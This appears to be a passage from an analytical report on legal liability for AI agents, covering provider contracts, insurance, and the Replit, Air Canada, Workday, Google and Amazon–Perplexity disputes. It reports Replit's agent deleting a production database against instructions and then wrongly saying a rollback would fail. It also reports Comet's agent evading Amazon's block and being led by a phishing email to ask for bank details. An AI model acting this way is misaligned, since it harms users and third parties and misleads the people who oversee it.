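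If somebody outside the contract suffers the loss and sues the provider, the provider may have to pay in full, because that person never agreed to the cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required the customer to reimburse it for third-party claims related to the customer's applications, and the cap did not apply to this reimbursement. A deployer that could recover only 50,000 from OpenAI might therefore have owed OpenAI 2 million. A court might hesitate to apply the clause to harm caused by OpenAI's own negligence, but it made no exception for such harm.

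Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower promise, which is to cover claims related to their inputs or data, or to use that breaks certain rules. Their obligation shrinks to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's breach or violation of law. But nearly everything an agent does begins with some input, and the two sides could disagree about when a claim relates to that input.

| Claim for 2,000,000 | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's May 2025 agreement |
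|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own loss, through the provider's ordinary negligence | Provider pays at most 50,000, and nothing for lost data or profits | Provider pays at most 50,000, and nothing for indirect losses |
| Stranger wins against the deployer over an agent's action | Deployer pays, and can recover at most 50,000 if the provider was at fault | Same |
| Stranger wins against the provider | Provider pays, unless the customer's narrower indemnity applies | Deployer reimburses the provider if the claim relates to its application |
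| Copyright owner wins against the deployer over an output | Provider pays in full, unless an exclusion applies | Same |

The cap gives even a provider worth billions a judgment-proof firm's weak incentive to prevent harm to its customers. Suppose each customer faces a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of the 2 million loss, and the provider could halve that chance by spending 1 million on the shared model. The fix would save each customer 10,000 a year on average, so it is worthwhile with 100 customers. It would save the provider only 250 a year per customer in liability, even if the provider always had to pay the full cap. Liability alone would therefore justify the fix only with at least 4,000 customers. The provider might make the fix with fewer customers because a safer model sells better, but that reason has little to do with the contract.

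Fees are also a poor measure of what a customer could lose. A hospital and a recipe website that pay the same fees have the same cap. A business in its first month may have a cap close to zero, because it has paid almost nothing.

Protection is weakest for experimental features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement accepted no liability for them. New agent features often start as betas, so customers carry nearly all the risk while nobody has much experience of how those features fail.

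### What providers promise to cover

The large providers do accept one substantial risk, which is intellectual property claims over AI output. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others by the end of 2023 in offering paying customers protection against such claims. If a copyright owner sues a travel agency over text the model wrote, the provider may have to defend the case and pay the whole judgment, without the usual cap on its liability.

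This roughly fits Calabresi's approach. The provider chose the training data and can filter the model's output, whereas the agency can hardly tell whether a paragraph resembles somebody's book. The promise also gives cautious businesses one less reason not to buy.

The exclusions could matter a great deal for agents, however. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from combining its service with technology it didn't provide, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion for output used in combination with other firms' products. A platform that connects a model to airline and hotel systems makes this kind of combination, though a court would still have to decide whether a particular claim arose from it. OpenAI also withdraws its protection if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, which gives customers a reason to leave them on.

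In an archived April 2026 list, Google (2026) extended its generative AI indemnity to customers using its agent platform with generally available versions of Google models such as Gemini. Google's cloud terms exclude models that customers own and upload, as well as separately licensed products, which can include other companies' agents. Two deployers could build similar booking agents on the same platform and have different protection because they chose different models.

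None of these indemnities covers a stranger whose hotel booking an agent cancels. A provider might reasonably argue that it can check its training data once for everyone but can't inspect every system its customers connect an agent to. That argument is weaker when the fault is in the model itself and affects many customers.

### Usage policies can decide who pays

Each provider also has a usage policy, which lists things that customers must not do with its models. This policy can determine who pays when something goes wrong. Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims against Anthropic that relate to use in violation of its policy, so the more uses the policy prohibits, the more claims customers may have to cover.

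Anthropic added a section on agents to its policy in September 2025, prompted by tools such as Claude Code and its computer-use feature, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. ConductAtlas found that Google extended its cloud restrictions to AI agents in October 2026. Customers may not, for instance, use agents for high-risk activities or to avoid fees.

Such rules make sense when the customer intends the harm. A provider should not have to pay when a deployer tells an agent to break into a rival's computer. The case is harder when a deployer gives an ordinary instruction and the agent chooses an unlawful way to carry it out, as in the Australian fitness-class incident. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibited customers from using its services in a way that violated third parties' rights. A provider could argue that the customer broke this rule through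 its agent, even if the customer never wanted the result. The customer could reply that the model's own choice caused the violation. If the provider's argument succeeded, the customer might be held in breach because of a defect in the model.

### Powers to monitor, suspend and change the model

The contracts also give providers ways to reduce risk after a sale. Anthropic may designate certain models as "Covered Models" and keep and review customers' inputs and outputs from them for safety, even if it earlier promised not to retain a customer's data. SaaSGuard (2026), a service that reviews contracts, reports that Google may log a cloud customer's prompts if automated tools detect possible abuse. In October 2024, Google added a clause on suspending customers for generative AI safety and abuse, and in April 2025 it added its first terms for agentic services (Google, 2026).

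Monitoring weakens the argument that providers cannot know what customers do with their models. If a provider can see that one customer's agents repeatedly try to delete other people's files, it can warn the customer, restrict the customer's access or repair the model. The provider may also be the only party that can notice the same failure at several unrelated businesses.

But providers are mostly allowed, not required, to use these powers, and the customer has little recourse if they don't. Suspension can also cause losses, and Anthropic accepts no liability for them, even if the suspension interrupts an agent that has cancelled one hotel booking and not yet made the replacement. A deployer needs a way to finish such work without the model, and a small travel agency may be less likely to have one than a large airline.

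OpenAI's 2025 agreement let it update its services but required it to notify customers if an update materially reduced functionality. The customer then had five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. A model update that made an agent quicker to take drastic action might not count as a reduction, but the customer would still be responsible for supervising the agent, whose behaviour would have changed since the customer tested it.

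### Replit's deleted database

A well-known failure in July 2025 harmed the customer who had chosen to use the agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for people who run software companies called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit. Replit's coding agent writes software from instructions in everyday language, and the company also hosts the finished product.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It deleted the production database anyway, which held the application's live data, including records on more than 1,000 executives and more than 1,000 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back.

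Lemkin was the decider, the end user and the main beneficiary, and also the person who stood to lose the data. Replit controlled the most important precaution, which was to prevent an agent that was still developing the application from altering the live database, but had not taken it. Lemkin could ask for a freeze on changes, but complained publicly that Replit offered no way to enforce one. The provider of the underlying model could also have reduced the risk by training it to follow such instructions more reliably, but even a model that follows them nearly every time is dangerous if a single command can destroy the data.

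Suppose terms like the three providers' had governed Lemkin's data loss. OpenAI now asks users to give agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review what they do. Lemkin had given a clear instruction. Setting a technical limit was up to Replit, and a review after the deletion would have come too late. Lemkin could have kept a separate copy of the data, as a business with valuable records should, but that would have reduced the damage without making the agent less likely to cause it.

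A contract claim would not have been worth much either. Anthropic's exclusion covers lost data. Lemkin had reported paying Replit a little over $600 in extra charges during the first few days, so a cap based on fees would have been small compared with the cost of losing a working company's database. If Replit had compensated Lemkin and then sought to recover the money from a model provider with similar terms, the provider's cap would have limited the amount. A platform pays more in fees than one customer does, but many of its customers may suffer losses at once.

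Replit responded quickly anyway. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, so that an agent working on new code would not be working on live data. Replit was also developing a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

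Reputational pressure thus led the provider to separate the databases, which contractual liability probably would not have done. Lemkin's audience included many potential customers, and a coding platform that deletes databases is hard to sell to them. The separation is also more valuable than a refund, because it protects other users from the same failure.

Replit separated development from production only after the accident, although this was already known to be a useful practice and software companies had long followed it. A firm that expected to pay for lost databases would have had a reason to separate them before releasing the agent.

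The damage to a platform's reputation also depends on who suffers the loss and who hears about it. Suppose a deletion costs a customer 200,000, and one deletion in fifty becomes public and costs the platform 1 million in lost business. The platform expects to lose 20,000 per deletion, a tenth of the customer's loss. An unknown shop owner may not get the attention that Lemkin did, and may be unable to show whether the agent or a badly written instruction caused the problem. Someone who isn't a customer has still less influence, because customers may keep buying an agent that works well for them while harming other people.

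### Insurance for the party left with the risk

A deployer that cannot pass a loss to its provider might pass it to an insurer. Businesses commonly buy general liability insurance, which covers certain injuries and property damage they cause to others. Before insurers wrote terms specific to AI, such a policy could cover an AI-related accident because nothing in it excluded one.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer can add a broad version that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury. A deployer has to check its own policy to find out whether either exclusion applies.

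The new exclusions would have made little difference to Lemkin. General liability insurance covers claims by other people, and standard American policies generally don't treat electronic data as tangible property. A business worried about a deleted database would look to cyber insurance or, if it sells technology to others, to professional liability cover. The exclusions matter more when an agent defames someone or gives an instruction that leads to an injury.

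The effect on incentives depends on how much the deployer owns. The earlier example had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 2 million loss. If strangers would suffer that loss and the deployer would be liable for it, the expected loss is 20,000 a year. The deployer should therefore use the agent if it would gain 25,000 from doing so, but not if it would gain only 15,000.

A large company without insurance can make roughly that comparison, because it could pay the 2 million. A medium-sized company might be able to pay but be ruined by it. It may give up the agent even at a gain of 25,000, because the average loss understates how much a small chance of ruin matters to it. Insurance at a price near 20,000 would let it keep a useful service.

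A judgment-proof company with only 100,000 in assets would use the agent for either gain and would not voluntarily pay 20,000 for full cover. The new exclusions don't cause this problem.

Insurance exclusions for AI can leave victims worse off. Landlords and business customers often require even small firms to carry general liability insurance. When those policies covered AI harms without mentioning them, some victims could recover money that the deployer did not have. An exclusion removes that source of compensation and may not reduce the small firm's use of the agent.

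Under the old arrangement, a business had little reason to limit the risk its agents added if its insurer charged the same premium with or without them. An insurer selling separate AI cover could charge a deployer more for giving an agent access to payments or live databases, and less for requiring approval before deletions. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, so some companies are willing to price such risks.

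If insurers know too little about agents to offer affordable cover, leaving the loss with the deployer does not give it the missing information. Placing some of the loss on the provider may be more useful, because the provider has test results and sees failures across many customers. But that works only if the provider can pay or find insurance itself. A defect in a widely used model could produce many claims at once, and insurers are wary of such losses because premiums from unaffected customers may not cover them.

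### When private allocation works

The best argument for letting firms divide losses by contract is that customers have different amounts at stake. Suppose a provider serves 99 businesses with an expected yearly loss of 100 each and one with an expected yearly loss of 20,000. If the provider had to cover all these losses and charged a uniform price, each customer would pay an extra 299 a year. The low-risk businesses would subsidise the risky one, which would have too little reason to limit its use of the agent. If each customer bears its own losses, the risky business has to consider the 20,000 when deciding how to use the agent.

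Contracts can also give each task to the firm that does it best. A bank might pay for closer monitoring and a higher liability cap, while a recipe website takes the cheaper standard service. The spread of copyright indemnities suggests that providers will accept more risk when it helps them sell. In Tsoy's model, shifting existing liability between firms changes neither safety nor profits if they can adjust the price, so a generous cap would mean higher fees.

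Published standard terms fit these assumptions poorly. The travel agency may not know how often the agent fails, so it cannot tell whether a lower price makes up for a low liability cap. A provider that sells by the token charges for computing, so two customers with equal usage pay the same even if one uses the agent to write jokes and the other to make bank transfers. Changing providers may not help much, because Anthropic and OpenAI have used nearly the same cap.

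Large buyers can negotiate better terms, which may improve safety for everyone if the provider responds by fixing the shared model. But they may just as easily get a higher liability cap for themselves, which doesn't help a small agency that uses the same model under the standard contract.

The contracts' dispute terms make it harder for customers to learn about failures that affected others. Anthropic and OpenAI both send most customer disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. If one faulty update costs 1,000 businesses 5,000 each, the total loss is 5 million, but few will find it worth bringing a separate case. The contract therefore weakens the provider's incentive to prevent failures even when every individual loss falls below the cap.

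People outside the contract are in the weakest position, because they cannot negotiate a lower price or a higher liability cap. A contract between a provider and a deployer doesn't take away their right to sue either one, but it can make the deployer responsible for the final bill even if it cannot repair the model and has too little money to pay. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would restrict some of these clauses, and European law prevents companies from using contracts to avoid product liability to injured people.

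## Court rulings on Air Canada, Workday and Google

Someone who sues over an AI system but is not a party to the provider's contracts needs a defendant whom a court will hold responsible. In British Columbia, a passenger sued Air Canada over a chatbot the airline used. In California, job applicants sued Workday, the company that provided a screening system, not the employers that used it. In Munich, two publishers sued Google over a system that Google built and ran.

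| | Air Canada | Workday | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | Air Canada | Employers, which choose the software and its settings | Google |
| Risk controller | Air Canada, and any supplier of the chatbot | Workday, and employers through their settings and staff | Google |
| Main beneficiary | Air Canada | Employers and Workday | Google |
| Who bore the loss | A passenger | Rejected applicants, if their allegations are true | Two publishers |
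| Position in December 2026 | Order to pay C$812.02 | No finding yet on whether the software discriminates | Interim injunction, which Google said it would appeal |

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full price, applied for the refund within a week and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

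Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to C$5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada did not use that well-known phrase itself. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. A California statute, AB 316, now rules out a similar defence.

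The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal found that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

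The tribunal did not name any precaution that Air Canada should have taken, or consider what one would have cost. It inferred carelessness largely from the chatbot's wrong answer, which the airline could not excuse. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but if they regularly reasoned this way, negligence would work much like strict liability. A business would pay whenever its chatbot misled a customer, and would have to consider whether to let a chatbot answer refund questions at all.

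Air Canada could probably have prevented this mistake more easily than anyone else. It knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them, whereas an outside supplier might not have known the rules.

It is unclear whether an outside company supplied the chatbot, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked and no supplier took part in the case. The ruling would affect such a supplier only if its customer asked for reimbursement, demanded a better product or went elsewhere. Suppose a fault in the supplier's software misleads 1,000 passengers, who lose C$650 each, and one in fifty sues successfully. The airlines pay C$13,000 in damages for C$650,000 of harm. Even a supplier that reimbursed the airlines in full would have little reason to spend much on a fix. Bad publicity might cost a supplier more, but the reports of this case named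 Air Canada.

### Principals, agents and authority

Air Canada's argument touched on agency law, the body of law about people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can then change the principal's legal position towards third parties. For instance, if a shop assistant sells a customer a coat, the shop has to hand it over.

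A principal is responsible for what its agent does within the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and what the agent can reasonably infer from that. Apparent authority covers what the principal's conduct leads outsiders to believe the agent may do. Suppose a travel agency privately tells a clerk not to approve refunds above 200, but puts the clerk in charge of the refunds desk. If the clerk promises a customer 300, the customer can usually hold the agency to it. The agency chose the clerk, has a reason to prevent a repeat, and can do so by training, disciplining or replacing them.

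The clerk also owes duties to the agency, including obedience and loyalty, and people can sue the clerk personally for some kinds of harm. None of this is true of a chatbot, because an agent in the legal sense has to be a person or an organisation. The tribunal in Moffatt's case therefore did not need to ask what authority the chatbot had, and it treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own.

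In the Workday case, "agent" has its legal meaning. The employers are the principals, Workday is their alleged agent, and the software is the tool Workday allegedly used to do the work they gave it. Unlike the software, Workday has money and can change its product.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it, starting in 2017, and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

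Mobley sued Workday under federal laws that apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), allowed the main claims to proceed. Judge Rita Lin noted that each law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can itself be liable.

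At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Mobley had alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with software that mechanically applies the employer's criteria. If an employer required a driving licence and the software only removed applicants without one, the vendor would probably not be an agent.

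Lin rejected two other claims. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had not shown that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, under which a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm.

Part of Lin's reasoning concerned what would happen if vendors were not liable. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor knowingly selling employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing that it does so. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, which meant that without agency liability, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination in her example.

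Workday also cited a 1993 appeals court ruling that supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination at work. The court reasoned partly that an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly stop it. Lin answered that Workday was not an individual with limited resources, and that nobody had alleged its customers tightly controlled its tools. Making the vendor liable would therefore add to what the employers' own liability achieves. This resembles the economists' reasoning, in which liability for the decider affects the risk controller only if the decider can direct it or bargain with it.

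Treating Workday as the employers' agent fits less well with the ordinary definition of agency, which requires the principal to have a right of control. An employer may have the right to switch off a ranking feature without being able to see how it ranks people, and that right may be enough control. But a stronger case that employers could not supervise the software would make Workday look less like an ordinary agent.

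Employers may also contribute to the risk. Mobley alleges that one tool can learn from a company's existing staff and from candidates the company has disfavoured. If so, the vendor's software repeats the bias in the employer's past decisions. Workday could test for such patterns across many customers, while an employer could turn the tool off or have recruiters read the applications it ranks low. The ruling leaves employers liable too, since they cannot escape the law by delegating their hiring. If Workday or the employer pays, an indemnity might pass the cost to the other.

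### Thousands of applicants in one case

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants to join the age claim in a collective action, which each person must opt in to. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were, in the words of the proposal, "denied employment recommendations". The test at this stage is close to plausibility, and passing it means only that applicants receive notice of the case. Workday can later use the evidence to argue that the applicants' claims are too different to hear together.

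Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Even if the software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation, it could still be part of the decision. Lin held that whether the software disadvantages people over forty was a question common to all the applicants.

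Grouping the claims affects Workday's incentives because proving bias in software is expensive. If a statistical study costs $500,000, no single applicant is likely to pay for it, but split among 15,000 people it costs about $33 each.

Private lawsuits also became more important after President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order went to the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley's case.

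On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) reports that she also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. In June she allowed the California claims to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

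The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to use them, and that no evidence shows the software ever scored most of the people in the collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

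Workday also questions whether its software caused the rejections. The plaintiffs say they were rejected or heard nothing back from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature, and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long run of rejections weak evidence that the software is biased. But most job applications fail at any employer, so the similar results don't show that the software is neutral either. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature.

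Such a test may be difficult, because Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages. The company told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That is a sensible precaution against deliberate discrimination, but a graduation date can reveal age, as Mobley's 1995 degree does. A vendor that doesn't know applicants' ages also struggles to find out whether its rankings disadvantage older people. If liability depends on what plaintiffs can prove, the vendor has less reason to collect data that would reveal a problem.

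The agency theory depends on employers having delegated a decision, so it also gives vendors an incentive to leave the final choice to a recruiter, which reduces their legal exposure. This makes applicants safer if the recruiter reads the applications with low scores. But if a recruiter with 1,000 applications opens only the 50 that the software marks "strong", the software has in effect rejected the other 950.

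### Google's AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. They are a useful contrast because Google alone decides whether to show them, controls how they work and earns money from the search engine. They are not agents, since they do not take actions for anyone.

Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". In January 2026, that search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher and a related company to subscription traps run by unrelated businesses. None of the pages Google cited made that connection. The publishers complained on 2 February, and a similar summary appeared eight days later.

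On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Under German law, search engines normally have to act only once they know of an obvious violation in somebody else's content. The court held that the summary was Google's own content, because the AI had evaluated the sources and made claims that none of them contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

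Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is responsible for a false statement even if further research would expose it. The summary made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Air Canada had made a similar argument about its web page. Both businesses offered people a quick answer to save them the trouble of looking further, then held them responsible for checking it.

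As in the Workday case, the court was concerned that nobody would be responsible. The publishers could not sue the websites in the search results, because those websites had not made the false claims. Limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would have left the publishers without a remedy for false claims that take some investigation to disprove.

The ruling is an interim injunction. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the ruling awards the publishers no damages for the original summaries. The court did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Google said it would appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

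Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and more than 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors are also harmless. But the scale matters for both care and activity level. Google could take more care by making its summaries more accurate, or reduce its activity level by not showing one when somebody searches for a company's name and "scam". The court noted that people can use a search engine well without the summaries.

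### Can agency law govern software?

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace people with software just to avoid liability. Suppose a human adviser costs a company 50,000 a year and causes 5,000 of harm, while an AI adviser costs 20,000 and causes 60,000. If the company pays for the harm in both cases, the human is cheaper by 25,000. If it is liable only for the human's mistakes, the AI is cheaper by 35,000.

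This is a good reason to hold deployers liable, but it does not settle the vendor's liability. If courts treated Workday's software as an agent and the employer as its only principal, they could dismiss the claims against Workday. Lin avoids this by identifying the company to which the employer gave the work.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, doubt that courts should apply agency law directly to software. They instead use agency law as a guide to what can go wrong when one party acts for another. An agent may exceed its authority or act disloyally, and outsiders may not know what it is allowed to do. Engineers can then look for ways to prevent each problem.

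Their main tool is the application programming interface (API), the set of requests one program will accept from another. An airline's API might let a booking agent search for seats and buy tickets but not cancel other passengers' reservations. A payment API with a limit of 500 blocks any larger payment, whereas a human clerk told not to spend more than 500 can still do so and face the consequences later. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls can be stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents.

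They combine interfaces with training that teaches a model which actions to avoid, and propose adding duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science. They also want AI agents to explain themselves to help users correct mistakes or stop an action before it happens. Loyalty is hard to specify when an agent serves several parties. A travel agency might want its booking agent to favour hotels that pay commission, while the traveller wants the cheapest suitable room. A human agent with this conflict would normally have to disclose it, but engineers first have to decide whether the AI agent's principal is the agency, the traveller or both.

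The main objection to relying on agency law is that software has no assets and owes no duties of its own. It is the extreme case of a judgment-proof injurer, with no savings or wages from which to pay damages. If a court held the software responsible for its own actions, the victim would go uncompensated and nobody would have a reason to improve the software.

Desai and Riedl largely avoid this objection because they do not try to influence software through incentives and penalties. But somebody still has to pay for a safer interface or better training. They mention a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The owner honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. Bearing the cost gave the owner a reason to make the software safer. This supports using agency law's rules for principals, even if its rules for agents do not suit software.

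Interfaces would have made little difference in the three court cases. Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt without making a transaction, Google's system only produced text, and Workday's ranking feature allegedly caused harm while doing what employers had switched it on to do. Interfaces are more useful for agents that book, buy or delete things, if the agents have to go through them. An agent that operates a web browser can click the same buttons as a human customer, so a website has to recognise the agent before it can limit it.

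## Perplexity's shopping agent and Amazon

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have argued since 2024 about whether a website must let in an agent that clicks the same buttons as a customer. Their dispute involves the host platform, the website or service on which an agent acts, which the booking-agent example did not focus on. Amazon sells nothing to Perplexity and buys nothing from it for this purpose, but it can try to block Perplexity's agent.

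Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court judge in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The Assistant works inside the user's password-protected Amazon account.

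### What the two companies wanted

Amazon's lawyer traces the dispute to November 2024 in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it ran itself. This could make it hard for customers to return goods. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

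In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent using its customers' accounts, where it looked like Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

Amazon complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that it didn't let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. It also pointed to security researchers who had found that Comet would follow a link in an obvious phishing email and ask its user for bank details. Perplexity replied on its blog that Comet stored Amazon passwords only on the user's device, and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity also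 accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive.

The user is the decider and gains the time the agent saves. Perplexity controls how the agent behaves and how well it resists attack, and earns money from the product. Amazon controls access to the store and pays to detect and investigate agents there. It also runs shopping tools that compete with Comet.

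Much of the argument concerned the user-agent string, a short label that browsers send to every website. Perplexity could have used it, at very little cost, to announce that an AI agent was active. Instead, Amazon's staff spent many hours working out how to recognise Comet. Perplexity was clearly the cheapest cost avoider, but Amazon could have used the label to block every visit. A provider has little reason to identify its agent if doing so gets the agent blocked.

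### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon asked for damages and a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the agent out while the case continued.

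Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close at the hearing but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an account holder can let an agent act for them but cannot give it access to Amazon's computers once Amazon has refused.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a service that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users had agreed to let it send promotional messages through Facebook. The appeals court held the service liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, because user consent was "not sufficient to grant continuing authorization", as quoted by PPC Land. Amazon had warned Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 before sending its formal letter in October.

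Chesney's treatment of the $5,000 loss threshold also favours host platforms. She counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet, so a host could meet the threshold by spending money to keep an agent out, whether or not the agent was dangerous.

Chesney also rejected Perplexity's request that Amazon post a bond, money the court could have used to compensate Perplexity if the injunction turned out to be wrong. A bond would have given Amazon a reason to weigh the losses from excluding a harmless agent.

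### The appeal

Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the injunction, according to a 17 March report (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old computer fraud law to AI (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

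On 4 August the court overturned the injunction. Chesney had asked whose permission counted, but Smith first asked who was entering Amazon's computers. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, and Smith held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. The user had therefore accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

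Amazon had argued that the agent's independent actions belong to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. Smith did not find this unreasonable, but noted that the statute is mainly criminal, so courts must resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that it had since dealt with the risks and that the expert could not fully reproduce them. Comet could still be unsafe, but the case shows that a host may have trouble proving a risk in court even when it sees every visit to its store.

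In the Air Canada case, the tribunal treated a chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it. Smith instead treated Perplexity's software as the user's tool. If courts applied this reasoning to an agent's mistakes, the shopper might have to pay for them even though Perplexity chose each click. Smith guarded against that inference by limiting the ruling to "access" under the two computer laws and leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that an agent that is more autonomous, or that communicates more directly with a website's servers, could still break the computer laws.

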